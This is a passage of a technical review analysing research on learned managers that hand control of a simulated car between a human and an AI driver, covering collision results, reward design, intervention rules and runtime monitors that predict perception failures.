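|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 (16%) | 26 (5%) |
| 15 | 126 (25%) | 110 (22%) |
| 20 | 155 (31%) | 114 (23%) |
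| 25 | 120 (24%) | 144 (29%) |
| 30 | 206 (41%) | 129 (26%) |
| 35 | 240 (48%) | 120 (24%) |
| 40 | 187 (37%) | 236 (47%) |

The learned manager did better than these random managers, with a total of zero in every corresponding scenario. However, the random manager did surprisingly well when it could choose often. With a choice every second, it avoided about 95% of the avoidable collisions at the four-way junction without using any information about fog, masks or colour.

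A simple calculation explains why. Suppose the car stays safe as long as the capable driver has control at some point while there is still time to brake, and the random manager makes k choices during that period. It picks the wrong driver every time with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

That is 50% for one choice, 25% for two and about 6% for four, close to the 47%, 22–29% and 5% at the four-way junction. If the manager could choose at each of ten steps, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. The timing of the choices also matters, and Fuchs and colleagues give this as a reason longer intervals do not always produce more collisions.

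Rapid switching can therefore avoid collisions in this simulator without any judgement, and only the learned manager was able to switch rapidly. The random manager chooses every ten steps, so it can change drivers at most 16 times on a trip through the T-junction, and it averages about eight. The learned manager changed drivers far more often in the fog-and-colour scenario, and its perfect safety record there may come partly from giving both drivers frequent turns. A better comparison would be with a random manager that changes drivers just as often.

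The results do not support the claim that the random manager makes many more sudden changes. An immediate reversal takes three consecutive steps, so a manager that keeps each driver for at least ten steps cannot make one. Fuchs and colleagues also credit their penalty with reducing reversals, but they did not train a manager without it for comparison.

The random results are probably not independent of each other either. Of the 140 collision counts, 18 are 26 and none is higher. Independent random choices would almost certainly have produced some higher counts, so the simulator may have reused the same sequence of random choices. If so, the five scenarios provide less separate evidence than they seem to.

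### Beating either driver alone

Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the managed team does better than either driver would alone. They did not report tests of the drivers alone, but the design of their cases determines what the results should be. The last column below adds a simple rule that gives control to the human whenever the human's view is good enough, and otherwise to the AI system.

| Who can succeed | Human alone | AI system alone | Simple rule |
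|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Only the human | Safe | Crash | Safe |
| Only the AI system | Crash | Safe | Safe |
| Neither | Crash | Crash | Crash |

Within any single case, a manager is expected at best to match the better driver. It beats both drivers only across the whole set of cases. If all four cases were equally common, each driver alone would complete half the trips and a perfect manager three quarters. The selection inequality predicts this gain when only the human would succeed on a quarter of all trips and only the AI system on another quarter. The gain depends entirely on how often each case occurs, and on a real road nobody has chosen those frequencies in advance.

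The simple rule also selects perfectly without any information about the AI system. If the human can succeed, the manager can choose the human whether or not the AI system could succeed too, and if the human can't, the AI system is no worse a choice. By the same reasoning, a manager could instead look only at the AI system's view.

A manager that had learned to judge only one of the two drivers could therefore get the same perfect result. This matters most in the colour scenario, where the AI system's picture still shows the other car and the inputs that Fuchs and colleagues list don't include the colour the system can't see. The manager may have had no way to tell when the AI system would fail, but a mask in the human's picture was enough for it to choose correctly.

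An experiment testing whether a manager compares the drivers would have to include cases where both are impaired to different degrees. The manager would then have to estimate, for example, whether a person in moderate fog is more likely to fail to see the other car than an AI system with a small blind patch. Fuchs and colleagues could also have hidden one of the two pictures from the manager and checked whether it made more mistakes.

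The strongest sign that the team could beat both drivers in the same case comes from trips on which neither driver was supposed to succeed. At the four-way junction at night, the average reward for these trips was −118.4. A crash scored −184 and a safe trip about −25, so around two fifths of the trips must have ended safely. In the noisy fog scenario at the T-junction, the average was −96.9, which suggests that about three quarters did.

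Fuchs and colleagues attribute the noisy fog result to luck, because the cars collide only if they reach the crossing at the same moment. Switching drivers can slightly change the managed car's speed, so it arrives a little earlier or later and misses the other car. In principle, a manager could learn to switch drivers for this purpose. But a driver who barely detects the other car might sometimes slow down just enough to miss it without any manager. Since the study gives no success rates for the drivers alone, the trips without a collision could reflect either the benefit of switching or settings that do not always cause a crash.

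### What the rewards leave out

Fuchs and colleagues report improvements in reward of up to 127% at the T-junction and 390% at the four-way junction. These percentages have little meaning because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. If success were worth 200 and failure 0, instead of 100 and −100, every trip would score 100 points more. The manager's best choices would stay the same, but the 127% would become 259% and the 390% would become 98%.

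The published figures also seem to compare different scenarios. They match the random manager's scores in fog (−152.6 and −98.1) against the learned manager's scores with masks (−67.0 and −20.0):

$$\frac{152.6 - 67.0}{67.0} \approx 1.28 \qquad\qquad \frac{98.1 - 20.0}{20.0} \approx 3.91$$

Comparing the two managers only in the mask scenario would give maximum differences of 112% and 465%. Avoidable collisions are a much better measure because they have a natural zero and a clear meaning.

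In the fog-and-colour scenario at the T-junction, the random manager even earned higher rewards than the learned manager when both drivers could succeed. The learned manager averaged −93.4, compared with about −67 in the mask scenario. The random manager's averages ranged from −68.9 to −92.7 across all seven intervals.

Reversals account for 16.5 of the 26.4 points that the learned manager lost compared with the mask scenario. The remaining 10 or so must come from longer trips, failed trips or both. The reward's margin of ±11.8 suggests that a few trips went very badly, since a small delay on every trip would have lowered the average without spreading the scores so widely. A collision on one of these trips might not appear in the count of avoidable collisions. That count covers collisions that choosing an error-free driver would have prevented, and here both drivers were error-free.

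Without the penalty for reversals, which the random manager cannot incur, the learned manager would have averaged −76.9, within the random manager's range. So there is little reason to think it did worse than the random manager, but no sign that it did better. The choice of driver does not matter in this case, and the learned manager's frequent changes of driver may have caused problems that leaving either one in control would have avoided.

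When only the AI system could succeed, the learned manager was safer but averaged a slightly lower reward. It averaged −93.6 with no avoidable collisions, while the random manager that chose every 15 steps averaged −89.4 with ten. The difference in reward is well within the margins of error, but a manager that crashed on about a fifth of its trips should not score about the same as one with no avoidable collisions. Their scores were close because early crashes save steps and the learned manager lost 11.9 points to reversals.

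It is unclear why this scenario caused so much switching. Another car's apparent colour changes as it approaches through fog, which may alternately raise and lower the AI system's chances of recognising it. But at the four-way junction, the same combination of fog and colour led to at most one change of control per trip whenever a driver could succeed. The network for the T-junction may instead have learned poorly. Deep Q-networks can turn out quite differently when retrained from a different random starting point, and Fuchs and colleagues do not say how many times they trained theirs.

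They suggest that future managers could be penalized for every change, or penalized more for more disruptive changes. Adding the current driver to the manager's inputs would also help it identify which choices would trigger the penalty. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, 2024) discourages changes through feedback that balances the team's performance against how often the manager intervenes.

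## A manager that steps in only when a safety limit is broken

The manager at the foggy junction could change drivers every tenth of a second, and in some scenarios it switched far too often. In the framework that Fuchs, Passarella and Conti published in 2024, the manager chooses much less often. It picks a driver at the start of a trip, and that driver stays in control until the car breaks a limit by going too fast, coming too close to another vehicle or colliding. A collision ends the trip. After any other breach, the manager intervenes by choosing again based on the current situation. It may keep the same driver, since the other one may be worse.

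Between interventions the manager observes nothing, including what the driver does. It also works without figures for the penalty for using each driver or for how each driver weighs speed against comfort. Fuchs considers this more realistic because nobody could measure exactly how much a person values a gentle turn or a wide gap.

### From one intervention to the next

A function β of the car's state s determines when the manager has to act:

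$$\beta(s, u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ breaks a limit and } u = 0, \text{ or the trip ends in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flag u is 1 if the manager has already made its choice in this state at this time step. Without the flag, the same state would trigger the choice repeatedly. The flag lasts for one step, so if the car is still too close a tenth of a second later, the manager has to choose again. During a long breach, this manager therefore works much like the step-by-step one.

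Between interventions, one driver with fixed habits is in control, so each step depends only on the present state and on chance. This makes the stretch an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves among "transient" states until it reaches an "absorbing" one, where it stops. Here the transient states are those within the limits. The absorbing states are those in which the car has broken a limit or the trip has ended. For a given driver, one matrix contains all the one-step probabilities:

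$$P = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ R & Q \end{bmatrix}$$

Q holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and R those of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The top row means that the chain stays where it stopped. The matrix Qⁿ gives the probability of being in each transient state after n steps, so adding up all the powers gives the average number of visits to each:

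$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}, \qquad B = NR$$

Each entry of B is the probability that a stretch starting in one state ends in a particular absorbing state. The manager needs only B for each driver, because B gives the probabilities of where choosing that driver will lead.

An invented example has two transient states, "clear road" and "approach", and two end states, "limit broken" and "goal". On clear road the car stays there or moves on to the approach, with probability 0.5 each. On the approach it stays with probability 0.8. In each step there, the human breaks a limit with probability 0.05 and reaches the goal with probability 0.15, while the AI system has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18. Then

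$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

A car that starts on clear road spends two steps there on average and five on the approach, whoever is driving. Multiplying by R gives

$$B_{\text{human}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{AI}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.10 & 0.90 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{bmatrix}$$

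The human breaks a limit on 25% of trips and the AI system on 10%. The two rows of each matrix are the same because every trip from clear road has to pass through the approach.

### Looking past the first breach

These figures don't settle who should drive, because a car that has come too close to another may still get away safely. The manager has to consider what it could do after the breach. Writing b(s′ | s, d) for the entries of B under driver d, the best value it can achieve from state s is

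$$V^*(s) = \max_d \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid s, d)\,\big[\, R_M + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

R_M is the manager's reward, and γ again reduces the weight of later rewards. The discount applies once per intervention, no matter how much time passes between interventions.

Suppose after a breach the human gets the car safely to the goal 90% of the time and the AI system only 60%, perhaps because the AI system rarely gets too close but recovers badly when it does.

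| In control from the start | In control after a breach | Trips that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2.5% |
| Human | AI system | 10% |
| AI system | AI system | 4% |
| AI system | Human | 1% |

The best manager starts with the AI system and switches to the human when a safety limit is broken. This approach fails less often than either driver alone. A manager that only counted breaches would also start with the AI system, but it would have no basis for choosing the human afterwards.

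Fuchs proves that Q-learning, a standard learning method, finds the best policy for this kind of problem. On average, each round of updating shrinks the largest error in the estimated values to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ at 0.9, an error of 1 falls to at most 0.9 and then 0.81. The proof assumes that there are a limited number of distinct states, that the manager visits each one repeatedly, and that each driver's behaviour is fixed. The guarantee doesn't extend to the driving experiments, because they have continuous positions and speeds and use neural networks.

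### A bounded penalty that may be too strong

The manager receives one reward, at the end of the trip:

$$R_M = \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}] - \tanh\!\Big(\delta \sum_x \rho_x c_x\Big)$$

The first term is 1 if the car reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. ρₓ is how often breaches of type x occurred, and cₓ is the penalty for that type, which is 5 for speeding, 20 for coming too close and 75 for a collision. The scaling factor δ is 300. The tanh function keeps the total penalty between 0 and 1, so the reward always lies between −1 and 1. This helps keep training stable, because a few very large penalties could otherwise distort the network's estimates.

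With the published values, the manager can hardly learn to prefer a driver who speeds a little to one who nearly hits people, which is what weighting the breaches differently should teach it. One speeding breach in a trip of 400 steps gives 300 × 5/400 = 3.75, and tanh(3.75) is 0.999. One breach of the distance limit gives 15, which makes the penalty 1 to many decimal places. A trip that reaches the goal therefore scores about 0 whether it had one breach or twenty, and a collision scores about −1. The manager would still learn to avoid collisions and to value trips with no breach, but it would have almost no reason to prevent more breaches after the first.

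The intended formula may divide the sum by 300. If it does, and ρₓ counts breaches, the penalty for a single breach would be about 0.02 for speeding, 0.07 for distance and 0.24 for a collision, which is much closer to the graded penalty that Fuchs describes.

Every choice in a trip gets credit for the final reward. This manager makes far fewer choices than the step-by-step manager, so it is easier to work out which choice mattered. A trip with three interventions has four choices, including the one at the start, so there are only 16 possible sequences.

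Fuchs trains the manager with soft actor-critic, a method that uses two kinds of network. The "actor" gives each driver a probability of being chosen, and the "critic" estimates how good each choice is. Training maximises the reward plus a bonus for staying undecided:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

H is the entropy of the policy π, which is highest when both drivers are equally likely to get control and zero when the choice is certain. α sets the size of the bonus, which keeps the manager exploring. If the critic's estimate is 0.8 for the AI system and 0.6 for the human, the actor should choose the AI system about 73% of the time with α at 0.2 and 98% of the time with α at 0.05.

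Training begins with trips that each driver completes or fails alone, followed by trips where control is assigned at random. The manager then starts to learn from its own assignments. It stores its experience and most often revisits the cases its networks predicted least accurately, a technique called prioritized experience replay.

### Teams with one faultless driver

Fuchs tests the manager in an extended version of CARLO, at a four-way junction without traffic lights. The managed car has to turn left, turn right or go straight. Two other cars slow down for each other, but they don't avoid the managed car unless they are following it. Each success rate comes from 250 trips, so its margin of error is at most about six percentage points.

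Fuchs compares the learned manager with the human alone, the AI system alone and a random manager. Like the learned manager, the random manager chooses a driver at each intervention, which makes it a fairer comparison than the random manager in the 2023 study. If the learned manager does better than the random one, the number of chances to change drivers is unlikely to be the main reason.

Seven of the ten teams pair a faultless driver with an impaired one. In one team, the human is too distracted to detect any other vehicle, while the AI system detects everything within range. The manager learned to rely on the AI system and matched the AI's success rate and number of breaches. It also learned to favour the faultless driver when the other had trouble with darkness, distance or colour.

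The best a manager can do in such teams is pick the better driver and stick with it, and the training makes that fairly easy. The manager observes each driver alone before it makes any choices, so a simple tally of completed trips could identify the same driver. Still, the result shows that the learned manager doesn't keep handing control to a much worse driver, as the random manager does. In most tests with distance-based impairment, the random manager's success rate was around the average of the two drivers' rates.

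In the night tests, the human did better at some manoeuvres in the more severe darkness than in the milder one. Each driver responds to the detected car it expects to meet first. Fuchs suggests that, with slightly better sight, the human may have reacted to one car and missed a more dangerous one. Improving an agent's sight a little may therefore make it less safe, and a manager that ranks drivers by how far they can see would choose the wrong driver in such cases.

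### Where the 187% comes from

In each of the other three teams, both drivers are impaired, so the manager could in principle do better than either driver alone. In two of these teams, the human drives in the dark and the AI system has trouble recognising cars of a certain colour. These impairments complement each other well because the human sees everything inside the headlight beam, including cars of the colour that the AI system tends to miss, while the AI system does better outside the beam.

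According to the abstract, the managed team achieved up to "≈ 187% that of the best solo agent performance". The detailed results give a different account. In one of the two severity settings, Fuchs reports these increases in the success rate:

| Manoeuvre | Increase over the better solo driver | Increase over the random manager |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn | More than 54% | More than 110% |
| Left turn | More than 175% | 187% |

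The 187% is therefore the increase in success rate over the random manager in the left turn, so the learned manager succeeded 2.87 times as often. The phrase "187% that of" would mean 1.87 times. The version that Fuchs posted in February 2024 has the same mismatch, and the next revision did not correct it.

The corrected figure is still large, partly because the drivers did so poorly alone. No team can complete more than 100% of its trips, so an increase of more than 175% means the better solo driver completed fewer than about 36% of the left turns. By the same reasoning, the limit for the right turn is about 65%. If the managed team completed 80% of its left turns, the better driver alone would have completed about 29% and the random manager 28%.

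The left turn is also the best evidence so far that changing drivers during a trip can help. If a manager chose one driver for each whole trip, even perfect choices couldn't complete more trips than the two drivers' separate totals added together, which is at most twice the better driver's total. The managed team completed more than 2.75 times as many trips as the better driver, so some of its successes must have come on trips that neither driver would have completed alone.

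This conclusion depends on how low the solo completion rates were. If the better driver completed 30% of 250 trips, the ratio would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.3 to 3.3, entirely above 2. If it completed only 10%, the interval would be about 1.8 to 4.2, which includes 2.

Fuchs suggests that the manager may have used the AI system in the dark and switched to the human for cars of the difficult colour. That would make ideal use of their complementary failures, but Fuchs doesn't report when each driver was in control. The manager might instead have learned that switching drivers changes the car's speed enough to slip between the other two cars. Switching at random doesn't seem to be enough, since the random manager completed slightly fewer left turns than the better solo driver.

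Elsewhere the gains were smaller or less clear. In the two settings with darkness and colour, Fuchs describes the managed team as doing about as well as the drivers alone, and often better. The third team pairs a human in the dark with an AI system whose detection fades with distance in every direction. This managed team also beat both drivers, but Fuchs gives no percentages. The paper's conclusion that managed teams were "most typically, significantly outperforming the best solo agent" can't apply to the seven teams with a faultless driver, because the manager could at best match that driver.

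Fuchs reports the number of interventions only for the team with the distracted driver and describes the other teams' numbers as similar, so it is unclear exactly how often the manager intervened in the teams that gained most. Fuchs points out that a low count could also be a bad sign, because a crash ends the trip before the car can break more limits. Counting actual changes of driver would measure disruption better, since the manager may keep the same driver when it intervenes.

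Fuchs made no numerical comparison with other methods because none seemed directly comparable. Testing the same ten teams with a manager that chose at every step who had control would have shown how much safety, if any, the new manager loses by waiting until a safety limit is broken.

### How close the manager comes to the best result

The best possible manager is easier to calculate in a grid world. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, tested the same kind of manager on three small mazes with "failure" cells that end the episode. All the agents could reach the goal without entering a failure cell, but some kept farther away from these cells than others. The manager intervened whenever an agent came within a set number of cells of a failure cell. Each team's score was the number of steps plus the number of interventions, averaged over 50 episodes,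 so lower is better.

The table gives the lowest possible score in brackets.

| Maze and team | Limit at 0 cells | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle Cliff, one agent indifferent to risk | 8.0 (8) | about 9.5 (8) | 13.1–13.4 (12) | 15.0 (15) |
| Angle Cliff, both agents cautious | 8.0 (8) | 8.0 (8) | 12.0 (12) | 15.0 (15) |
| Maze, one agent indifferent to risk | 14.9–15.2 (14) | 15.4–15.5 (15) | 18.5–18.9 (18) | 21.0–21.8 (21) |
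| Maze, both agents cautious | 17.0 (14) | 17.0 (15) | 19.0 (18) | 23.0 (21) |
| Hallways, every team | 15.0 (15) | 15.0 (15) | 18.0 (18) | 24.5 (24) |

Most scores are close to the best possible. The cautious teams lost up to three points in the Maze because no agent would take the short route past the failure cell.

The results in Angle Cliff with the limit at one cell are less favorable to the manager. Each pair of cautious agents scored 8.0, which means they took the shortest route without an intervention, so one agent must have covered the whole route. Since this was true of every pairing of the three cautious agents, at least two of them could do it alone. Yet when the manager had one cautious agent and one that was indifferent to risk, it averaged about 9.5. In at least two of those three teams, it would have done better to leave the cautious agent in control throughout.

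Fuchs and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to agents that became confused in parts of the grid they had rarely visited. A manager can perform worse than its better agent even in a very small world where that agent needs no help.

### Later experiments with people

None of these tests included a human driver. Fuchs names trials with real users and in simulators such as CARLA as the next steps. *Optimizing Hybrid Human-AI Decision-making with Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs's doctoral thesis from October 2024, presents the framework as the last stage of the project.

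Other researchers have since tested people and AI systems together on tasks with many decisions, but with different ways of sharing control. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. An AI system narrowed the available actions, and the person chose among those that remained. A learning algorithm adjusted how much choice the person had. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and more than 2% better than the AI system alone, which itself did far better than unaided players. The small gain over the AI system matters more here because it shows that real people can improve on the results of a stronger AI system when each decision affects the next.

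In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people decide for themselves when to delegate to an AI. Across 24 question-answering matches, 23 experts working with 16 AI agents made 387 decisions about whether to hand over a question, each before seeing the AI's answer. The teams did better than the people or the AI systems alone, but the experts often chose badly about whether to rely on the AI. A learned manager might make better choices, but it couldn't wait for a broken safety limit before stepping in, because a quiz has none.

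### When the breach comes too late

Waiting for a breach works only if the new driver still has time to prevent a crash. In Fuchs's simulator, a safe distance is at least 10 metres, and the manager's limits are similar to those the drivers use. The car goes straight on at up to 9.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared, so to stop from top speed it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{9.5^2}{2 \times 1.8} \approx 25 \text{ metres}$$

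If a car at top speed comes within 10 metres of a stationary vehicle before the manager intervenes, even a perfect driver will hit it. Full braking delays the impact by little more than a tenth of a second and lowers the impact speed to about 7.4 metres a second. If the other vehicle were crossing instead, the delay could prevent the collision, but at the same top speed that vehicle would move only about 1.3 metres further.

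The limit makes more sense for turns, where the cars have to slow down. From the maximum left-turn speed of 3.5 metres a second, the car can stop in 3.4 metres. It can stop within 10 metres from speeds of up to 6 metres a second. Real brakes are much stronger than the simulated ones, and at 7 metres per second squared the car would stop from top speed in about 6.4 metres. But if a person needed a second to react, the car would travel another 9.5 metres before it started braking.

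A wider limit would give earlier warning but also cause more interventions. In Angle Cliff, moving the limit from one cell to three raised the best possible score from 8 to 15. If the route was still eight steps long, the manager intervened on seven of them, so it was again choosing at almost every step. A better compromise would be a limit that grows with speed, which could stay at a few metres in a slow turn and extend beyond 25 metres on a fast, straight approach. The framework allows this because β can depend on anything in the car's state.

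The intervention function also depends on measuring the state correctly. A speedometer is enough to detect speeding, but a driver who hasn't noticed a crossing car will often be driving at a legal speed. In that case, only the distance limit can reveal the sensing failure before a collision, and checking it requires detecting the car that the driver missed.

The earlier example shows how much depends on this. Starting with the AI system and changing to the human after a breach gave a failure rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the human alone. Now suppose that the manager's sensors miss half of the breaches, so that the AI system stays in control in those cases. The failure rate rises to

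$$0.10 \times (0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40) = 2.5\%$$

and the manager has lost its whole advantage over the human. If the sensors miss more than half, the team does worse than the human would have done alone. That could easily happen if the manager relies on the AI system's own camera, because the mud that caused the breach would also hide it from the manager.

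## What a manager can know about an agent's failing sight

If mud hides a crossing car from both the manager and the AI system, the manager has no basis for taking control away from the AI system. This could hardly happen in the 2023 simulator, because the white rectangle in the AI system's picture marks exactly where it cannot see. Mud on a real lens leaves a blur, which a program has to recognise as mud before the manager can act on it.

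Nothing in the picture marks the colour failure, so the manager can learn of it only from the crashes that follow.

The noise in Fuchs and colleagues' tests was fairly harmless because it made the manager overestimate the fog or darkness about as often as underestimate it. A manager that shares a camera with the AI system would make errors in one direction, because the road looks emptier than it is when the camera misses something.

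In the 2024 framework, Fuchs gives the manager its own view of the road, but the manager can't access exactly what the drivers observe. It has to estimate their views from things like the weather, the time of day and blocked sensors, and Fuchs assumes it has a model for doing so. This is closer to a real car, but the manager's own view still has to come from a sensor. In the Tesla crashes, the software meant to detect a poor view failed along with the software meant to detect the vehicle ahead.

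The human's view is even harder to obtain. The simulator renders it, including the fog, but no sensor in a real car can measure what a person perceives.

### Substitutes for seeing what the driver sees

Weather and light are easy to measure without the AI system's camera, but they predict only how drivers do on average, and a manager can't use them to detect mud on one lens. They can also mislead it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, on everyday photographs and on a separate set showing rain, snow and fog. The program found 64.3% of the people in the everyday photographs and 66.1% in the bad-weather ones. A manager that relied on the weather alone would have wrongly predicted a drop. The two sets differ in more than the weather, though, so this doesn't show that fog is harmless.

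Disagreement between sensors is more specific. If the radar detects something where the camera shows empty road, one of them is wrong, although the manager still has to work out which. If both sensors miss the van, they agree, so the manager gets no warning.

A program can also compare the present picture with earlier ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car is stopped ahead and a tracker keeps a record of objects from one picture to the next. The tracker drops the car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A manager that compared the tracker's record with each new picture could detect the problem at the first miss, though it would have to ignore the many single misses that correct themselves. The method fails if the detector never found the car, as happened in some of the Tesla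 crashes.

To estimate what the human has seen, the manager can use a camera that tracks their eyes, but the camera may not work when the manager needs it. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for version 15 of FSD, which list better availability of camera-based attention monitoring when drivers wear hats or sunglasses. Even a perfect eye tracker measures only where a person is looking, so the manager can learn more from a gaze in the wrong direction than from one in the right direction. Someone staring at a phone has probably not seen the crossing car, but someone staring at the junction may also have missed it because of fog or because they were thinking about something else.

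A manager can use past outcomes to judge both the human and the AI driver without a theory of why either fails. But most failures to see have no consequences. If a driver misses a red light at an empty junction, the crossing is recorded as safe.

### How often monitors catch a missed object

The AI system's own uncertainty seems the most direct clue, and researchers have worked for years on programs that predict when a driving system is about to fail. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool tried this in 2018 using images from the car's cameras, and others used missed traffic signs and the car's recent path between 2019 and 2021. Fuchs and colleagues cite some of this work and suggest combining it with delegation, though their own manager does not. Current versions of these programs, called runtime monitors, check a detector while it runs.

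*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) estimates the risk that CenterPoint, a neural network that finds road users in lidar scans, has just missed something. Each layer of CenterPoint produces many grids of numbers, called activations. TRIM reduces each grid to its mean, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A second, much smaller network estimates the risk from these figures for the last four scans, which span a second and a half.

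The test used 6,019 scans from 150 recorded drives in which the positions of other road users were known. A scan counted as a failure if CenterPoint missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. This happened in about 15% of scans.

The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. TRIM reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only the current scan. CenterPoint's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. An object that the detector misses may have no confidence score. Yatbaz and colleagues also suggest that scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, so the highest confidence score in such a scan is usually high.

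A monitor that sounds the alarm at a lower estimated risk can catch more failures, but it also raises more false alarms. The last column below follows from the 15% failure rate.

| Failures caught | Successes that trigger a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

An alarm on every scan would be correct 15% of the time, so the result in the bottom row is little better than having no monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM only alongside other evidence.

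The alarm might still be useful to a manager, which only has to determine whether the human or the AI system is less likely to miss something. At the setting that catches 80% of failures, the AI system misses something in 22% of scans with an alarm and in 7% of those without. Suppose a human misses something in 12% of scans, whether or not there is an alarm. If the manager gives the human control after each alarm, the team's failure rate is 9.6%, compared with 12% for the human alone and 15% for the AI system alone.

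Two assumptions make this result look better than it is. The first is that changing drivers is instant and has no drawbacks, though the alarm sounds in 55% of scans, so the manager might have to do it very often. The second is that the human finds the scenes that are difficult for the AI system no harder than the rest. If the human instead misses something in 18% of the scans with an alarm and about 5% of the others, the human's average is still 12%, but the team's failure rate rises to 12.9%. The manager would then do better to ignore the monitor and leave the human in control.

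Earlier warnings would give the manager more time. In a slightly weaker version of TRIM, the AUROC was 0.697 for failures half a second ahead and 0.668 for failures 2.5 seconds ahead. But Yatbaz and colleagues point out that many of these failures may be earlier misses that continued, so the figures don't measure how early the monitor can warn of a new miss.

Zimmermann and colleagues monitor pictures instead of lidar scans, and their program checks only for missed people. It compares YOLOv8's activations with a summary of the same picture from DINO, a general-purpose image model. It is trained to make the two agree when YOLOv8 has found everyone and differ when YOLOv8 has missed someone. They set it to reject about 5% of the pictures in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. Among the everyday photographs that passed, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% without the monitor. The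 AUROC was 0.929.

The monitor sets aside pictures in which YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, but it does not help YOLOv8 find them. A manager would then have to decide whether the human is likely to do better.

DINO and YOLOv8 also process the same photograph, and the test counts only people whom an annotator could mark in it. Someone completely hidden by mud on the lens would not be counted. A high score is therefore evidence about recognition errors but provides little evidence about blocked views.

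### When a 50% risk means 24%

The manager needs both drivers' risks on the same scale to choose between them. A monitor can rank scenes well by risk and still produce misleading risk estimates. The published detection and false-alarm rates imply that when TRIM put the risk above 50%, the detector had missed something in only about 24% of cases. One likely reason is that Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on a balanced selection of scans, in which failures were far more common than on the recorded drives.

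The monitor is therefore badly calibrated, which can lead the manager to choose the wrong driver. Suppose the manager knows that the human would miss something in 35% of such scenes. If it trusts the monitor's estimate that the AI system has a 50% risk of missing something, it gives control to the human, although the AI system's true risk is 24%.

This is easy to correct with enough records. An engineer counts how often failures occurred at each score and replaces the score with that frequency. A manager trained on outcomes can learn the same correction. Either correction is valid only while failures remain about as common as they were in the records.

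Suppose the car drives into a dust storm, where the AI system misses something in half of all scans, while the monitor still catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 50% of successes. The probability of a failure when there is no alarm is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

Even though the monitor works as well as before, a manager trained in ordinary weather would estimate the risk at 7%, about a quarter of its actual level, and leave the AI system in control.

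The monitor will probably get worse too. Zimmermann and colleagues tested theirs on six unfamiliar kinds of picture without changing its alarm setting. In the bad-weather set, the monitor raised the share of people detected in accepted pictures only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across all six sets, which also include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, that share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, and the average AUROC fell to 0.803. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its results contradict this.

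A program could instead flag unfamiliar conditions, so that the manager knows when to distrust its estimates. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three such methods, which predicted failures poorly on everyday photographs, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, because detectors often fail in familiar scenes. The methods could still be used to warn that old calibration no longer applies. In the manager that Balazadeh and colleagues built, the margins serve as this kind of warning because they are wide wherever it has few observations. A deep Q-network produces a value for each driver in any weather, without indicating how much experience the value is based on.

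### Learning from failures without causing them

A manager learns to handle unfamiliar conditions through experience of them, and it learns most from the cases where a driver fails. Suppose that in fog of a particular density, one driver fails in 1 of every 1,000 approaches and the other in 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the manager would need about 23,500 approaches from each driver, with about 70 failures between them. The result would apply only to that density of fog.

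Those failures cause no harm in a simulator, but the manager learns when each driver fails according to the simulator's rules, including any mistaken assumption in those rules about which driver the fog affects.

Recorded drives are a better source for the AI system's failures, because they can supply examples without a crash. Yatbaz and colleagues ran the detector on recordings and compared its output with the annotated objects. They found 3,040 scans with a miss in the recordings they used to train their monitor. A carmaker could do the same with any new version of its software, including on recordings of trips a person drove.

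One pitfall is that a detector tends to do better on data it has learned from, so its mistakes there may be fewer and of a different kind. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on pictures from the collection that YOLOv8 had learned from, although they tested it on others. Another pitfall is that a recording cannot respond to a different driver. It can show that the AI system would have missed the van at this moment, but not whether the system would have braked in time two seconds later, after approaching at another speed.

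There is no equivalent for the human, because nobody can replay a recorded junction through the driver's mind and list what the driver failed to notice. Researchers could show the recording to people in a driving simulator, but those people would know they were in an experiment. A manager trained on recordings will therefore tend to have much better information about the AI system's weaknesses than about the human's.

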